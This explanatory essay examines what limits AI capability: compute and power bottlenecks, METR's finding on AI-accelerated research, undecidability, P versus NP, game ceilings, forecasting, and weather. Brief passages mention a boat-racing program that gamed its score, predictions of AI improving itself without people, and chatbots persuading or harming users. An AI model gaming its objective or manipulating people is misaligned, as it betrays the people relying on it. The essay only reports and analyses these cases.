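Electricity also constrains the growth of compute. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about twice as much as now. It expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth, and it doesn't think developers will build everything they have planned. Effective compute has recently grown much faster than a doubling by 2030, so to keep up its recent growth, developers will have to get much more effective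 compute from each unit of electricity.

It's unclear whether any of these bottlenecks will slow progress soon. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, looking at unpublished data on training and compute. It found no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said it had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the work and was not confident in the conclusion. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

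The same investigation found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was sure that faster growth in compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of it, very tentatively, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, the fastest recent gains came from better methods found with the help of AI, and slower growth in compute would slow progress less than the scaling laws imply.

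Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the finding as evidence that in less than a year AI systems may be able to improve themselves without people, because he sees no obvious obstacle. METR is more cautious because its estimate relies on an index of easily verified tasks and so may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow.

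Data could limit a system's breadth even if compute doesn't. Epoch suspects that abilities are largely separate, in which case each kind of task needs its own training data for every improvement. It notes that developers are investing heavily in practice tasks for particular industries. Epoch sees no limit in principle to covering every kind of task this way, but thinks improvement would continue across the board only as long as growth and investment keep paying for it. A general system built this way would be closer to a very large collection of specialists than the word "general" suggests, though it could combine what it had learned.

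Paying for data works best where someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. A developer can generate a million mathematics problems overnight and have a computer mark every attempt, but cannot carry out a million mergers to see how they turn out. A developer could train a model on mergers in a simulated business world, but the model would learn what succeeds in the simulation, much as the boat-racing program learned what scored points in its game.

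## What would stay out of reach however much compute a machine had?

Shortages of money, electricity or training data may slow scaling, but a richer company or a more efficient chip could ease any of them. Other limits would hold even for a machine with unlimited compute. These range from theorems to vague guesses about how much of the future anyone could foresee.

### A method for every statement

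A kernel like Lean's can check any formal proof, because a proof has a finite number of steps. Deciding whether any given statement has a proof is harder. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method to do this in 1928, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that none exists.

A simple program can find a proof of any statement that has one. It goes through every possible text, shortest first, and runs the kernel on each. If the statement has no proof, the program runs forever, and nobody can tell by watching it whether there is a proof longer than the texts it has tried.

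Turing started from a simpler question, whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose some program, H, always answered this correctly. A programmer could write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no program can always answer the question correctly.

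The result also means that no method can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. If a program stops, the list of its steps amounts to a proof that it stops, and a sound system has no proof that a program stops when it doesn't. So a method for deciding whether "this program stops" has a proof would also decide whether the program stops.

Mathematicians expect a program that searches for a contradiction in set theory, and stops only if it finds one, to run forever. If they are right, Gödel's theorem implies that even a machine with unlimited compute could not prove within set theory that the program never stops.

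Turing proved that no single method works for every statement, but his result doesn't rule out an answer to any particular problem. For example, nobody knew that the Riemann hypothesis had a proof until one was found.

### Finding and checking

Sometimes a method exists but takes too long. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to work out who wins from a given chess position grows exponentially with the size of the board. If the time doubled with each extra row, a computer a thousand times faster could handle boards with only about ten more rows. The theorem doesn't restrict ordinary chess, which has a fixed number of positions, though there are more than 10 to the power 40 of them and no computer could list them all. It also concerns certainty about every position, which an engine doesn't need to beat people.

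Searching for proofs raises the same difficulty. If a proof can have at most 100 symbols, chosen from a set of 30, a computer has finitely many texts to try, but there are more than 10¹⁴⁷ of them. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a letter that Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel pointed out that if a machine could find a proof of length n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave all their thinking about yes-or-no questions to it.

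Computer scientists now call this kind of question P versus NP. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in modest time, in the sense used in the theorem on interactive proofs. NP is the class of questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in modest time. If the two classes are the same, any solution that is easy to check is also easy to find. As of December 2026, nobody has proved whether they are the same.

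If P equals NP, a fast method exists for finding formal proofs, as long as the proofs aren't too long. 张 (2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*) says logistics, engineering design, drug research and encryption would change too. People could also use the same method to confirm quickly that a puzzle has no solution, and might not need a 200-terabyte record like the one for the Pythagorean triples. But "fast" here allows the number of steps to grow as any fixed power of the problem's size, n, and a method that took n^100 steps would be useless in practice.

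Most computer scientists expect that P doesn't equal NP. If they are right, no machine could quickly solve every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, an online essay, points out that this would hold for every possible reasoner. Machines could still solve many large puzzles, because the limit applies to the hardest cases. For example, Heule and colleagues' solver took two days to finish a problem of a type that is as hard as any in NP.

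Someone judging a machine can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP problem whether or not P equals NP. The answer would affect only how much she needs an inventive machine to find the solution.

AI has recently made progress on a related problem. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP doesn't equal VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says this problem has been a "warmup" to P versus NP since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers with n rows. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. The best known method takes about 2 to the power n steps, far more than the proofs show are necessary, so nobody knows exactly how many are needed. An Oxford researcher whom 张 cites thinks P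 versus NP itself still needs new mathematical methods.

### Perfect play

In some games, people know exactly how good a machine can get. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Their program, Chinook, never loses, and no future machine could do better against an opponent that plays perfectly.

Chess has the same kind of ceiling when few pieces are left. To build an endgame table, a program lists every position with a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move. It then repeatedly marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. When no more positions can be marked, the rest are draws. Programmers have built such tables for positions with up to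 seven pieces, including the kings. One of the wins takes 549 moves, and no grandmaster can explain why most of them are necessary. But anyone can understand how the table was built, and a general system with a million times the compute could only match its results.

Mathematics also has limits that more compute can't remove. Multiplying two square grids of numbers by the school method takes eight times as much work when the grids are twice as wide. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI found a method whose work grows as the width to the power 2.25, so doubling the width multiplies the work by about 4.8. OpenAI also proved that no method can have a lower exponent, though further improvements can make the method more practical on real hardware.

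### Chance

No one can write down rules that determine the result of a football match or an election, so even a perfect reasoner would sometimes predict it wrongly. Forecasters measure their errors with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose that, given all available evidence, an event has a 70% chance of happening. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any other forecast q has an expected score of 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is worse. Someone who says 50% without looking at the evidence has an expected score of 0.25, so perfect reasoning improves the expected score by only 0.04.

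With so little room for improvement, it takes a long track record to show who is better. A forecaster who says 80% for every such event expects a score only 0.01 worse than the ideal forecaster's, and luck moves the difference on a single question by about nine times as much. After about 340 questions, the ideal forecaster's expected lead is twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

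The 0.21 limit applies only to a given body of evidence. A forecaster with a private poll might know that the chance is really 95%. Compute can't supply a poll that nobody has taken, although it can draw more out of the evidence people already have, and nobody knows how much more is there.

### Weather

Weather forecasts go wrong because small errors in the measurements of today's weather grow. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by about twenty days, because a thousandfold is about ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another twenty days.

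The real atmosphere may be harder to predict. In the strong form of the butterfly effect, the smallest errors grow fastest, so each improvement in accuracy extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the next two, the next one and so on, no degree of accuracy could add more than eight days in total.

Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 study of an early computer model, in which errors doubled every five days. They also cite a 2019 estimate that cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

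AI models have improved forecasts within that range. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the European weather center's AI system has errors 5 to 15% lower than its physics-based model for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, this is like having up to one more day of warning. The center still finds it very difficult to forecast weeks three and four. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues find in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) that many AI models become unstable when they run that far ahead.

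*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent AI weather models miss the rapid early growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues explain why in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). The training data leave out small, fast motions of the air, so the models learn the average effect of these motions without the errors they cause. The researchers compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version that advances a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances an hour at a time had more realistic error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only two days.

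Vonich and Hakim think the two-week limit may be wrong. They used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, to forecast from 732 starting points in 2020. For each one, they adjusted the starting conditions, within roughly the usual measurement error, until the forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86%. When they tuned a smaller set of forecasts over 32 days, those stayed useful for 27.5 days.

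Nobody can adjust the starting conditions this way in real time, because doing so requires knowing the future weather. The adjustment might also have compensated more for GraphCast's faults than for errors in the measurements. When the researchers put the adjusted starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Since Pangu-Weather also improved, the adjustment probably corrected some real errors in the starting conditions. But a model that misses the fast growth of small errors can't be used to determine how much that growth limits forecasts of the real atmosphere.

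Scientists have misjudged such limits before. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an estimate that learning to forecast the weather from past records would take 10^30 years of data, but AI models do it with about 40 years.

### Are most tasks like chess?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess has given people the wrong idea of what superhuman machines could do. Machines win at chess because people calculate slowly, and few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their work, Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess. He says people are limited by computation in chess, by the nature of the task in writing, and by missing knowledge in medical research.

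If he is right, more compute would raise a machine far above people only in fields like chess. A superhuman writer might not please human readers much more than the best human writers do. A medical researcher needs facts that only experiments can provide, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, however clever its designer. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* similarly argues that for most important tasks, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power.

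One critic of the essay replied in 2026 with the example of predicting protein shapes, where earlier methods had stalled at around 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. Biologists seemed to lack knowledge rather than speed, and to need laboratory work to determine each missing shape. But AlphaFold worked out many of the missing shapes from those already on record. So a field that seems to need more experiments may partly need better use of old ones, and people can't easily tell until a machine has tried.

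The critic also doubted that the failures of the best human experts show how random the world is. Narayanan and Kapoor called the unavoidable part of a forecaster's mistakes "irreducible error" and thought people were already close to that limit in two fields. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The critic thought results were already proving both predictions wrong.

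### Forecasting and persuasion

Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best language models and projected that the models would catch up in November. They seem to have caught up sooner. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute cautioned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the results were more consistent with a tie than with the models being ahead.

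Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the people had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. It also suspected that the machines were copying prediction markets, because the benchmark shows forecasters the current market price on some questions and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by August and found that none reliably beat the market price, though the superforecasters and the leading AI system came closest.

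Comparisons with people who are still competing give similar results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, in which a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had won by 20. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

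The prediction about forecasting has therefore survived so far, but only just. Machines have caught up with trained people without clearly passing them. If people are already near the limit of what can be predicted, the machines' scores should soon level off. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives a 70% chance that machines will instead far surpass the best people. Its evidence includes the finding that Metaculus professionals beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the markets in a study of sports betting beat it by only 0.04, so world events are more predictable than football.

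The essay then roughly estimates how much forecasting could still improve. If a prediction market gives 50% to an event that will happen, the essay's guess is that the best possible machine would give it between 54% and 62% on average. These figures rest on analogies, including one with chess, so they could be far off. But they show how a machine could be much better than every human forecaster and still look unimpressive on any one question.

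All these contests test predictions of whether something will happen. The company considering a merger needs to know what would happen if it merged and if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year ago. Researchers are preparing a new test, and until it is done, success in forecasting tournaments is weak evidence of how well a machine can predict the merger's effects.

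On persuasion, the critic cited a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than a human opponent in online debates if it had personal details about the person it was debating. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and the prediction was about people acting against their own interests. The critic also pointed to people who had harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Those cases are serious, but they don't show whether a machine is better at this than a manipulative person. The prediction remains largely untested, partly because a proper test would be unethical.

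### Using a ceiling to judge a claim

People can check a claim against a known limit without understanding the machine behind it. If a company advertises a program that can tell whether any given piece of software will ever crash, the claim is false, because such a program could also decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible. A chess engine that announces a forced win in a position the endgame tables list as a draw has made a mistake. This holds whether the machine is narrow or general, and however good its record is.

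Astral Codex Ten suggests that even the easiest question in sport, whether the best team in a league will beat the worst, may be only 90% certain. If so, no forecaster who hasn't seen the results can expect a Brier score below 0.09 on matches. A bot that averages 0.05 over a season has probably seen the results in advance.

A claim to have passed a limit deserves more suspicion the more firmly the limit is established. A claim to have beaten the matrix exponent of 2.25 contradicts a proof, whereas a claim to forecast the weather usefully for 25 days contradicts only an estimate, which Vonich and Hakim have given some reason to doubt. Anyone who hears the forecasting claim should first check whether information from the future leaked into the forecast, but should not dismiss the claim if the check finds no leak.

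Extra breadth and compute add little near a performance ceiling. Two machines that both play an endgame perfectly will get the same result, whatever else either can do, so it makes sense to choose the one that is cheaper to run or more transparent, usually the endgame table. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* notes that a task can leave little room to outperform people, either because they already do it almost perfectly, as in tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

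Nobody knows in how many fields the best people fall far short of the best possible performance. They do in multiplication, which Newman writes in Second Thoughts is not inherently difficult, though people are terrible at it. They evidently do in mathematics too. In chess, a one-pawn head start was enough for top players to beat the machines that first overtook them, and according to Astral Codex Ten they now need about 2.4 pawns. The best players are therefore at least that far from perfect play, but no one could have measured this gap before machines played that well.

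For most questions that companies and governments want answered, nobody has proved a limit on how well a machine could do, and no machine is far enough ahead to reveal one. The merger's outcome depends partly on facts that a machine could reason about, such as the leases, partly on facts that the other company hasn't disclosed, and partly on events that haven't happened yet. More compute helps directly only with the first kind. An adviser, human or machine, who is 95% sure that the merger will still look wise in ten years is probably claiming more than anyone could know.
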